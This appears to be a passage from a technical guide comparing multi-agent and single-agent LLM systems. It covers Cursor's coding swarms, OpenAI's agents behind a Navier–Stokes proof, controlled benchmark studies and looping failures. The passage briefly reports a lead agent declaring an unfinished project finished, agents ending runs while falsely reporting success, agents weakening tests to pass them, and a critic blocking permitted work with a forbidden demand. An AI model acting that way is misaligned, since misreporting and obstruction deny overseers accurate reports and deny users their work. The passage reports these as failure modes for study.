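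This reviewer breaks Yan's original rule about sharing context. Cognition says this works because a shorter context leaves the model more attention for the code, and because a reviewer without the instructions has to question what it sees. Devin, which has the instructions, then filters the reviewer's reports to avoid making changes the user didn't want. The figures come from Cognition's own product, and they count the bugs found without measuring how many false alarms came with them.

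In another design, a small, fast model does the work and calls a larger one for help. Cognition's SWE-1.5 was too weak for this, because it often failed to call the larger model at the right time or with the right question. Pairing two strong models with different skills worked better.

Cognition also lets a manager agent split a large job among several copies of Devin, which work in parallel on separate virtual machines. The copies write at the same time, so the single-writer rule can hold only within each piece of work. Cognition hasn't worked out how one copy should tell the others about a discovery that changes their work.

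### Cursor's parallel writers

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has let hundreds of agents write to the same codebase. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) and *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describe the designs Cursor tried while building a web browser from scratch.

In the first team, all agents had equal status. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was meant to let only one agent edit the file at a time, but agents held it for too long, failed to release it, crashed while holding it or edited the file without it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three, because the rest were waiting.

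Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but no agent was responsible for the whole project, so agents avoided the difficult parts and made small, safe changes.

In the next design, a planner set out the approach, a lead agent assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. Most of the coordination problems disappeared, but every cycle had to wait for its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change until the next cycle. Cursor therefore removed the judge and had the lead agent plan continuously. The lead agent then had so many duties that it began doing the workers' tasks itself, assigned too few new ones, and declared the project finished when it wasn't.

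In the final design, a root planner writes no code and can delegate parts of the job to subplanners, which can delegate in turn. Each worker has its own copy of the code and no information about the wider system. When it finishes, it sends the planner that set the task a handoff with its results, concerns, findings and departures from the instructions. Planners keep receiving these handoffs and can change direction at any time.

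Cursor removed two other checks that slowed the work. One was an integrator, an agent that had to approve and merge every change and became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. The other was a rule that the code had to be free of errors before every commit (a saved set of changes), so a single typo could stop all the agents while many of them tried to fix it at once. Cursor now accepts a small, steady number of errors, and Lin suggests a final clean-up before release.

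The system ran for a week without human help, made up to 1,000 commits an hour and wrote more than a million lines of code. Those figures measure activity, not the quality of the browser. Cursor never intended the browser for outside use, and Lin later wrote that it "fell far short of polished software".

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a better-controlled test from July 2026, which compared the old system with a redesigned one using the same models and the same four-hour limit. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database engine, from its 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access. Cursor scored the results on millions of database queries that the agents didn't know about. After four hours, the new system scored between 73% and 85% with four combinations of models, while the old one scored between 11% and 77%. The new system later reached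 100% with all four combinations.

With Grok 4.5 in every role, the old system made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new system's rate, but most of that work was probably wasted. Cursor paused the run before it reached two hours of active work. In the table, a merge conflict means that two agents made incompatible changes to the same code.

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old system, under 2 hours | New system, 4 hours |
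|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Code packages | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |

The three SQL packages are the kind of conflict Yan predicted, because planners with no information about each other had solved the same problem separately. Cursor responded by making decisions visible while keeping many writers. Planners now settle design questions before delegating, and no two branches of the work may decide the same question. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and code that relies on a decision includes a reference to it, which the compiler checks. If two documents conflict, another agent reconciles them. A neutral agent also resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or give up their own.

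Agents also maintain a "Field Guide", a folder of useful discoveries, and every new agent receives its index. A length limit forces agents to choose what to keep. Reviewers are given different information, such as a worker's full trace, only its output, or only the codebase, to make them less likely to miss the same errors.

Cursor introduced these changes together, so we can't tell from the test which of them mattered. Cursor was also testing its own product, and it compared one team of agents with another, not with a single agent. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists some runs as "solo", but the label seems to mean that one model filled all the roles. A perfect score on queries doesn't establish that the database would keep its data through a power cut.

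The costs varied more than the scores. Using GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, whereas using Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as workers cost $1,339. The workers accounted for $9,373 of the first total and $411 of the second. The cost of planning is a poor guide to the total cost. Replacing Opus with Fable 5 made the planning slightly cheaper, but the workers used several times as many tokens, and The Decoder gives the total as $2,234.

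At this scale, even the version control software needed replacing. Cursor built its own system, which handles peaks of about 1,000 commits a second. Anthropic also moved to an in-house system after the number of changes it merged each day grew more than tenfold.

### The agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI has used far larger groups of agents for mathematics. In September 2026, it published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) partly describes how the agents worked.

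OpenAI divided the agents into groups and let each agent exchange messages within its group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The groups received different versions of the problem, with some trying to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth and others trying to prove that it does not. Alongside these groups, nearly 100 agents worked on a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and answered it in about 50 hours.

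That success led OpenAI's researchers to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler result. Later, they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. This limited sharing may help because groups that can't message each other are less likely to adopt the same mistaken idea early on, but can still benefit from each other's progress. OpenAI didn't test whether it helped.

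The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in the proof-checking language Lean and verify it. Because Lean checks every step, the proof's correctness doesn't depend on how well the agents coordinated.

The agents' roles are not public. OpenAI's account mentions no planners, workers or critics, and it doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents divided the problem, stored partial results or settled disagreements. People did part of an orchestrator's job by choosing the problems, moving agents between them and arranging the exchange of ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

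The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens for every message. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, each would have sent an average of about three messages an hour. They probably worked alone for long stretches between messages, though a few agents may have sent a large share of them.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) estimates that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million. The model was unreleased, so its real cost may differ, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives also put the figure in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI reported no attempt by a single agent, or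 a much smaller group, with the same number of tokens, so this run doesn't show how many agents the proof needed.

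## When several agents beat one: controlled comparisons

Anthropic's and Cursor's accounts of their own agent teams can't show whether several agents are better than one, because a team usually does much more work than a single agent. A fair test gives one agent the same task, the same tools and, as nearly as possible, the same budget. That agent's score is the single-agent baseline.

### Five ways to organise the agents

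*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large controlled comparison run at Google and MIT. The first version covered 180 combinations of model, benchmark and team design. Kim and Liu (2026), in a summary with the same title, wrote that teams do much better on tasks that can run in parallel and worse on sequential ones. The paper's revised version adds two benchmarks, for 260 combinations in all, and statistical checks that weaken several of the claims.

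The six benchmarks cover financial research (Finance-Agent), finding facts spread over many websites (BrowseComp-Plus), crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft), office work such as email and scheduling (Workbench), fixing reported problems in real software (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench). On each one, Kim and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five architectures:

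- **Single agent.** One model works in a loop and sees the whole history.
- **Independent.** Three agents work on the task separately. The program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator divides the task among three workers, reads their results and can start further rounds. The workers don't exchange messages.
- **Decentralised.** Three agents without a leader debate for three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
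- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages with each other.

The cost of working as a team is the coordination overhead,

(T_team − T_single) / T_single

where T is the number of turns, meaning exchanges of reasoning and response. A centralised team took 27.7 turns on average and a single agent 7.2, so its overhead was 20.5/7.2, or 285%.

| Architecture | Turns | Overhead | Average success |
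|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

Centralised and decentralised teams took almost four times as many turns as a single agent for about the same average success. The averages for single agents and centralised teams seem to cover only the four original benchmarks. Averaging the published results for all six gives 45.5% for single agents, 44.0% for centralised teams and 46.1% for decentralised ones, which doesn't change the conclusion.

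### Large gains on finance, large losses on crafting

The averages are similar because gains on one benchmark cancel losses on others. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for three of the team designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
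| Workbench | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6.5% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

These are relative changes, so +80.8% on Finance-Agent means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and −50.3% on PlanCraft means a fall from 56.8% to 28.2%.

To explain the difference, Kim and colleagues compared traces from the two benchmarks. In one PlanCraft task, the agent has to make a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern), moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The centralised team gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting needed its own worker, because looking up a recipe takes one call and every agent can see the inventory. The team spent its turns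 on messages about a task that takes three actions.

In the finance trace, a single agent searched for news about a merger, then looked at company filings, and spent five more turns following up sources one at a time without covering enough. In the centralised team, one worker read regulatory news, another read the filings and a third looked into the effects on operations. None of them needed another's result to begin, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

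The traces are good evidence that finance tasks suit a team because their parts are separable. Identifying such tasks in advance is harder. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and Finance-Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) scored almost the same, although teams had opposite results on them. The score also isn't an independent prediction, because it is partly based on how much teams had lost on each benchmark. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference in results to how well the tasks divide into parts, but they judged that after seeing the results.

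### Was the budget really equal?

According to Kim and colleagues, every architecture had the same budget, an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. The settings allowed a single agent 10 rounds of reasoning and tool use. A centralised team could run five rounds, with three workers each taking three steps per round, for a total of 45 steps excluding the orchestrator's. Single agents also had about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams. Since their success rates were nearly equal, this implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, an audit of nine comparisons between teams and single agents, classes the study as approximately matched on iterations, not on tokens.

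If the teams did have a larger allowance, their losses on PlanCraft are even stronger evidence against using a team there, but part of their gain on Finance-Agent could come from extra searching. Raising the single agent's limit might not have helped by itself, because the agent averaged 7.2 turns and so usually stopped before reaching the limit. Instructing it to keep searching might have helped.

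The budget was also small, at 4,800 tokens. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem averaged about ten times that for each message they sent. A 4,800-token task fits easily in one context window, so the study can't show how teams do on tasks too long for one.

### Error amplification

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because a single agent already fails about half the time. Kim and colleagues also report a more familiar measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

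The average success rates give similar or smaller numbers. A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks and an independent team failed 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralised teams the ratio was 1.01. The comparison still suggests that checking the workers' results is useful, since independent teams did worst on five of the six benchmarks. But the independent teams were unusually handicapped because the program pasted their outputs together without choosing between them, even though a vote would have taken almost no extra compute.

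Kim and colleagues also used a regression to predict scores from properties of the model, task and team. Neither the trace-level figure nor its combination with the number of tools had a significant effect. The regression uses the same overhead and amplification values for an architecture on every benchmark, so it can't easily separate their effects from those of other differences between architectures.

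### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues propose a rule for choosing between one agent and several. Once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents brings diminishing or negative returns. The threshold comes from two terms in the regression,

0.040 × N − 0.236 × P × N

where N is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents and P is the single agent's success rate, both in standard deviations from their averages. The terms cancel when P = 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

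Both coefficients are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be much lower or higher. The second has a p-value (the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect) of 0.004 if all 260 results are independent. But results on the same benchmark share tasks and tools. When Kim and colleagues grouped the results by benchmark, the p-value rose to 0.105, and they now call the effect directional, not confirmed.

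They still describe the threshold as their most robust finding, because the effect of the single agent's success rate, taken on its own, remained significant after the grouping (p = 0.004). But that effect is positive, which means that all architectures tend to score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. This is unsurprising and doesn't show that extra agents stop helping.

The two benchmarks added in the revision provide better support for the threshold, which matched 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The published scores give the same figure, 15 out of 16, if the best of the four teams is compared with the single agent. The one exception is SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5, which scored 65% alone and 70% in a decentralised team.

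This test is lenient for models below the threshold. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, with a typical confidence interval of about 20 percentage points either way, so the best of four team scores will often beat a single agent's score by luck, especially if the single agent was unlucky. If the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams instead, the rule matches 13 of the 16 cases, including all seven at or above 45% but only six of the nine below it. Luck may also have raised some of the single-agent scores above the threshold. Even so, the evidence that teams rarely help a strong single agent is better than the evidence that they usually help a weak one.

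The benchmark averages include exceptions in both directions. A single agent completed 62.9% of Workbench tasks, while a decentralised team completed 66.4%. A single agent completed only 34.4% of Terminal-Bench tasks, but a centralised team did worse.

The full regression is a modest forecasting tool. It explains about 37% of the variation in results held back from the fitting, but a version with only model capability, number of tools and number of agents explains 36%. Kim and colleagues report that the full regression correctly predicts the best architecture in 87% of held-out cases from the same benchmarks. When they tried it on three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) with BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted for each that hybrid teams would do best.

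The best team did beat the single agent for each of these models, by 3 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 14 for each Gemini model. The main experiments used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and weaker models. Stronger models have since overtaken all of them. If the threshold is real, better models will push more tasks above it, so a team that was worthwhile in 2025 may not be worthwhile now.

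### Giving the single agent more attempts

One agent can also use more compute, most simply by answering the question several times and taking a majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency. Comparing a team with a single attempt by one agent therefore confuses the benefit of repetition with the benefit of teamwork.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the effect of debating from the effect of collecting several answers, using results by Choi and colleagues, who tested debates among five agents. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate 71.5%, and a vote over the debaters' five separate first answers 74.7%. The debate began with those same answers, so it used more tokens than the vote, but it scored lower.

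Matching the number of agents with the same number of attempts isn't enough to equalise the cost, because debaters also read each other's messages. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages before replying, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers. Here r is the length of an answer as a share of prompt and answer together. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, that is 15 + 20 = 35 answers. A fair baseline for this debate would be a vote over 35 attempts.

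Across the nine studies in the audit, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines that had repeated attempts or a matched budget. Five of the studies reported both a single attempt and a vote. In those five, teams beat the single attempt in 123 cases but lost that advantage against the vote in 53 of them. A method by Ke and colleagues was 8.9 points ahead in the paper that introduced it but 2.4 points behind in a later audit by others.

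The average of −4.2 points isn't an estimate for teams in general, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not search systematically for studies, and six of the nine included were designed as sceptical tests of claims about teams. The audit also uses only Kim and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so it leaves out the large gain they found on Finance-Agent.

*MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt more than 20 methods in one codebase with the same inputs and scoring. On ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and programming, most of the general-purpose teams scored close to simple voting.

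| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.9% | 62.1% |
| One attempt, told to reason step by step | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Vote over several attempts | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| Debate | 62.4% | 63.6% |
| AutoGen (two agents in conversation) | 53.8% | 57.6% |
| MAS-GPT (a model designs a team for each question) | 63.6% | 63.4% |

MAS-GPT led with Llama and voting led with Qwen, both by small margins. Token budgets could differ between methods, so these leads may come from extra computation. The scoring method made a larger difference than most of the designs did. AgentVerse, a team of agents, scored 79.0% on a mathematics benchmark when an LLM compared its answers with the correct ones, but 25.6% under fixed text-matching rules. Huang and colleagues checked the scoring by hand and found that the LLM agreed with people more than 98% of the time, while the best rules agreed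 65% of the time. A poorly chosen scoring rule can therefore make one design look far better than another because their answers are formatted differently.

### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, fixed the number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested four models, without tools, on two sets of questions that require several facts in succession, such as finding a person's employer and then the founder of that company.

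One of the five teams closely resembles the planner-executor loops that developers use for long tasks. Its workers carry out the planner's steps in turn, each with a share of the budget, and an aggregator writes the final answer. Another team works on subtasks in parallel, and a third debates. The table shows average accuracy over all the models and questions.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Planner and workers in sequence | Subtasks in parallel | Debate |
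|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

The teams led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for much useful reasoning. Above that, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. At 10,000 tokens, debate nearly matched the single agent, but the sequence of planner and workers was still about four points behind.

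The budgets were upper limits, and Gemini's interface doesn't report thinking tokens reliably. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the sequential team wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent, which would normally favour the team. The team considered more people, places and organisations per question, which sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent missed. More often, it strayed from the question. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the team was right on 72. On 23 of the 124, the team's reasoning contained the correct answer, but its final reply didn't.

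Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that agents pass on. If the messages depend only on C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An ideal single agent with the full context is therefore at least as good as a team working from messages.

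The argument has two limits. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, and a team may collect information that the single agent doesn't have. The workers in the finance trace searched and read, so their messages contained facts that weren't in the original question. The inequality applies to such a team only if the single agent has made the same searches.

Tran and Kiela tested the first limit by damaging the text of the questions. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent did better. At 70%, the sequential team was clearly better. Blanking out tokens gave a similar result, but when tokens were deleted, the single agent had a small lead at the highest level of damage. The single agent also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. This last test is closest to a long job with a cluttered history, so the experiment gives only weak support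 for using a team to cope with clutter. The experiment also used only one model, Qwen3-30B.

Dividing information among agents can also make results much worse. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five agents running a small Llama model had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw the facts that favoured a wrong candidate, but each saw only two of the six facts that favoured the right one. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. Every agent mentioned all the facts given only to its kind of agent in just 6% of cases. A stronger model might share information better, but the experiment shows why it makes little sense to split up material that one agent can easily read.

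Coding agents seem to have similar difficulty sharing work. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best ones "lose nearly half their capability when paired up to share work".

### Right answers without teamwork

A team's success doesn't prove that its members worked together as intended. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) studied methods that use training examples to choose the agents' roles or the connections between them. They trained a team on one subject, such as law, and tested it on others.

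Some teams failed badly when tested on a new subject. Much of the worst failure came from the answer format. A team trained on true-or-false questions got 0.6% of legal questions right because it kept answering "true" or "false" to questions with several options. Teams trained on multi-step questions, science or mathematics scored 62% to 63% on the same legal questions, almost as well as the team trained on law (63.5%).

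The team trained on law scored 41.8% on science questions, slightly more than the team trained on science, but its members often ignored their roles. A "legal text extractor" tried to solve physics problems, and in another case a validator ignored the earlier answer and solved the problem again. This is what So and colleagues call illusory coordination, where the system gets the right answer because each model is capable, not because dividing the work helps.

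The study measured how well each agent kept to its role, giving a high score to output that resembled the agent's role description but not the other agents' outputs. The legal team's score on science questions was only 22% of its score on legal ones, although its accuracy held up. Across six subjects, the correlation between this score and accuracy was close to zero, ranging from −0.10 to 0.11.

The measure may be partly at fault, because it compares the meaning of texts automatically, and a correct calculation needn't resemble a mathematician's job description. When So and colleagues replaced the agents' roles with those learned in other subjects, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points, so the roles did matter. Changing the connections between agents had a much smaller effect, ranging from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 3. An LLM judge attributed about 59% of the failures in 100 traces to problems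 with roles or connections.

These experiments compare teams with other teams, so they don't show how a single agent would have done with the same budget. They do suggest a way to check whether a role is useful, which is to remove it or replace its messages and see whether the result changes. If a critic's comments make no difference, running the critic wastes part of the budget.

### Where to put the stronger model

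A team with the budget for only one expensive model can use it for the orchestrator or for the workers. Kim and colleagues tested both options with centralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Strong and weak model | Strong orchestrator | Strong workers | Strong model in all roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

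Strong workers did better in all three model families, but only by two to five points on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The paper gives two figures for the all-Sonnet 4.5 team, 43% and 32%, so it is unclear whether the mixed Claude team beat it. For GPT-5 and Gemini, both mixed teams did far worse than a team using only the strong model.

By contrast, *Planner Matters!*, by Wu and colleagues, concluded that a web agent gains more from a larger planner than from a larger actor. But the two studies' systems divide the work differently. In that paper's system, the planner takes part in every step, and the actor turns its decision into a click or some typing. In the BrowseComp-Plus teams, a worker decides what to search for, which pages to open and what counts as evidence, and takes up to three steps before the orchestrator sees anything. Such a worker does much of what the other study calls planning,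 and if it misses the relevant page, even an excellent orchestrator has nothing to combine.

Both results are compatible with giving the stronger model to whichever role makes the hardest decisions. This is an interpretation, since neither study tested the other's arrangement and both measured fairly small differences. In Cursor's database test, a strong planner with cheaper workers did well, perhaps because the planner settled the main design questions before the workers began. For the guesthouse, a cheap executor may be enough if the plan specifies the tables and the rules for unpaid bookings. If the plan contains only "build the payment page", the executor has to make those decisions well.

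### Tasks that suit a team

The clearest reason to use a team is that the task has parts that don't depend on each other's results, as in Finance-Agent but not PlanCraft. The parts must also be large enough to justify the extra messages, and looking up a recipe was too small.

Teams also have an advantage when a task requires more reading than one agent can handle well, or when different agents can gather different evidence. This is the most plausible reason to use a team for long research, but also the least tested, because the controlled studies mostly use short tasks. If all the material fits comfortably into one context, the experimental evidence favours using one agent.

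A low single-agent score leaves room for a team to do better, but doesn't guarantee that it will, as the Terminal-Bench results show. The number of tools isn't a dependable guide to whether a team will help either. Kim and colleagues found that teams lost more on tasks with many tools, but the effect was no longer significant once they grouped results by benchmark. Decentralised teams also did slightly better than single agents on Workbench, which has 16 tools.

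Several agents also need a good way to combine their results. MAKER could count votes, and a team of programmers can run tests. But a test suite helps a single agent too, so if only the team can use it, the comparison measures the value of the tests, not of the team.

In the guesthouse project, choosing a payment provider would suit several agents. Each could study one provider's fees, refund rules and technical documentation, and an orchestrator could compare the reports. The booking and payment pages are a poorer fit because they are closely connected. One agent could build them in order and run the double-booking tests after each change. A team might finish sooner, but it would be worth paying for only if it also did better than that one agent with the same tests and budget.

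## Loops that stall, repeat or never finish

In some runs, a team of agents keeps calling tools, writing messages and using tokens without getting any closer to finishing the job. Vinay (2025) points out in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that such runs have no built-in failure signal, so they tend to fail indirectly, for example through a timeout.

### Stalls, livelocks and mistimed endings

A run stalls when its agents keep acting but get no closer to finishing the task. Repetition means taking the same step again when nothing relevant has changed. For example, the guesthouse agents should run the double-booking tests after every edit, but if they run them five times on the same code, they have probably wasted four of those runs.

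In a deadlock, every agent is waiting for another, so none can act. The agent building the data model might wait for a list of the columns the booking page needs, while the agent building the booking page waits for the finished tables. In a livelock, the agents keep responding to each other but undo or repeat each other's work. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes robots that each back away to let the other pass. It also distinguishes livelock from oscillation, in which the same pattern keeps recurring. A livelock doesn't have to return to an earlier state, because robots can dodge each other in a new way every time and still make no progress.

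A run can also end too late or too early. An agent may keep working after the task is complete, or after it is clear that the agents can't complete it. It may also end the run with work unfinished, usually while reporting success. Both mistakes come from misjudging whether the work is done, so a change that prevents one can easily cause the other.

### A livelock in the guesthouse project

Suppose the booking and payment pages are both built, and the payment test passes using a sample booking whose arrival date is in the past. The critic then returns a request for stricter date checks.

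| Turn | Agent | Action | Site refuses past dates | Payment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critic | Rejects the booking page because a guest can choose an arrival date in the past | No | Passes |
| 2 | Booking executor | Adds a date check that runs whenever the site saves a booking | Yes | Fails |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Runs all the tests and assigns somebody to repair the payment test | Yes | Fails |
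| 4 | Payment executor | Removes the date check from the code that saves bookings | No | Passes |
| 5 | Critic | Rejects the booking page because a guest can choose an arrival date in the past | No | Passes |

The payment test fails at turn 2 because marking a booking as paid saves it again, and the new check rejects bookings with a past arrival date. By turn 5, the agents are back where they started.

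Each agent acts reasonably. The critic is right that nobody should be able to book a room for a past date, and the booking executor applies the check to every new booking. The orchestrator is right to have a failing test repaired. The payment executor may not edit the test, which is sensible because an agent could otherwise pass any test by weakening it. The payment executor has also found a real bug, since a guest who pays on departure would fail the same check.

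The site has to refuse past dates for new bookings but still accept payments for existing bookings. Checking the date only when a guest creates a booking would satisfy both requirements. But each executor receives only its own instructions, so neither knows about the other's requirement. Each repair succeeds by the executor's own measure but breaks the other requirement, so the site always meets only one of the two.

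A limit on each agent's retries doesn't catch this. Suppose the harness allows three attempts per assignment. Each executor succeeds at its first attempt, and returned work counts as a new assignment, so the counter resets and never goes above one. A limit on the whole run would eventually end the loop, but that might take a long time. If one cycle takes six minutes and 120,000 tokens, a run left alone for eight hours will repeat the cycle 80 times and use 9.6 million tokens.

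The loop can also be harder to recognise than it looks in the table. The booking executor might write the check differently each time or put it in a different file, so no two versions of the code are identical.

Conversations between just two agents can be unstable. *What are you talking about* describes an experiment in which a designer agent and a programmer agent worked together, in 12 combinations of seven open models. Their conversations did not reliably produce a correct or stable solution.

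### The planner that repeats a failed plan

A planner whose plan has failed may write nearly the same plan again. Suppose a payment provider rejects requests from a guesthouse's site because the owner hasn't activated the account. The first plan is to connect the site to the provider and make a test payment. The second adds a step to check the connection, and the third splits that step in two. All three fail at the same request because only the owner can activate the account.

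A planner can repeat a failed plan because it lacks information about what went wrong. After a context reset, it may have no record of the earlier plans. Or it may receive only the message "payment test failed", without the payment provider's explanation. Even with the full explanation, the same model may misinterpret the goal in the same way again.

More attempts help only if a later plan can succeed where earlier ones failed. If each new plan had an independent 30% chance of working, five plans would give an 83% chance of success (1 − 0.7^5). But if the planner understands 30% of such tasks and misunderstands the rest every time, five plans succeed on 30% of tasks, the same as one plan.

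*AMAZe* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses database indexes, which are structures that speed up searches. At each step, a planning agent decides whether to add an index, combine existing ones, revise the selection or stop. In practice, the agent sometimes revised the same selection repeatedly or asked for a combination when none was possible. Li and colleagues added a second agent that reviews past actions and suggests what to do next. They also limited the total number of steps across all agents.

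Rewording makes this kind of repetition harder to notice. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops" among sales agents. An agent sends a fluent, relevant message, the other side rejects it, and the agent tries the same approach again in new words. The three payment plans likewise differ only in ways that don't address the reason for the failure.

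### The critic that never approves

A critic can keep a loop going by demanding something the executor isn't allowed to do. *Constitutional Gating* calls this a "compliance deadlock". In its example, the other side will continue only if the sales agent clicks a link or signs a confidentiality agreement, both of which are forbidden. The agent politely declines, the other side doesn't change its demand, and the conversation gets longer. In the guesthouse project, a critic might refuse to approve the payment page until it sees a real charge go through, although the owner has ruled out real charges during development. Better code won't satisfy this critic, so somebody has to change the demand or the rule.

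A long list of criteria can have a similar effect, even if the critic is usually right about each one. Suppose the work must pass 27 criteria, the number in one of Anthropic's sprint contracts, and the critic wrongly fails sound work on each one 3% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, sound work passes a review only 44% of the time (0.97^27) and needs 2.3 reviews on average. If the false alarm rate is 10%, sound work passes 6% of the time and needs about 17 reviews. Each needless revision may also damage the work.

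In the experiments in *Testing the Planning Claims*, ReAct agents ran out of steps far more often when a critic had to approve every action.

### Ending too late or too early

Some agents keep running after they have finished the task. In AutoGen's group chats, a program ends the conversation when an agent writes an agreed word, such as "TERMINATE". Users have reported that weaker models sometimes omit the word and keep thanking each other instead. Similarly, the index advisor's language model didn't always stop recommending indexes when it should have.

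*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "infinite agentic loop" for cases where an agent can repeat model calls, tool calls or handoffs without an effective limit. The developer's own code may not contain a visible loop. For example, a framework might send every failed result back to the planner by default, with no stopping rule except the model marking the task as finished. Hou and colleagues built a program that searches code for such paths and ran it on 6,549 agent projects. This kind of search can find loops that could run forever, but it can't measure how often they do.

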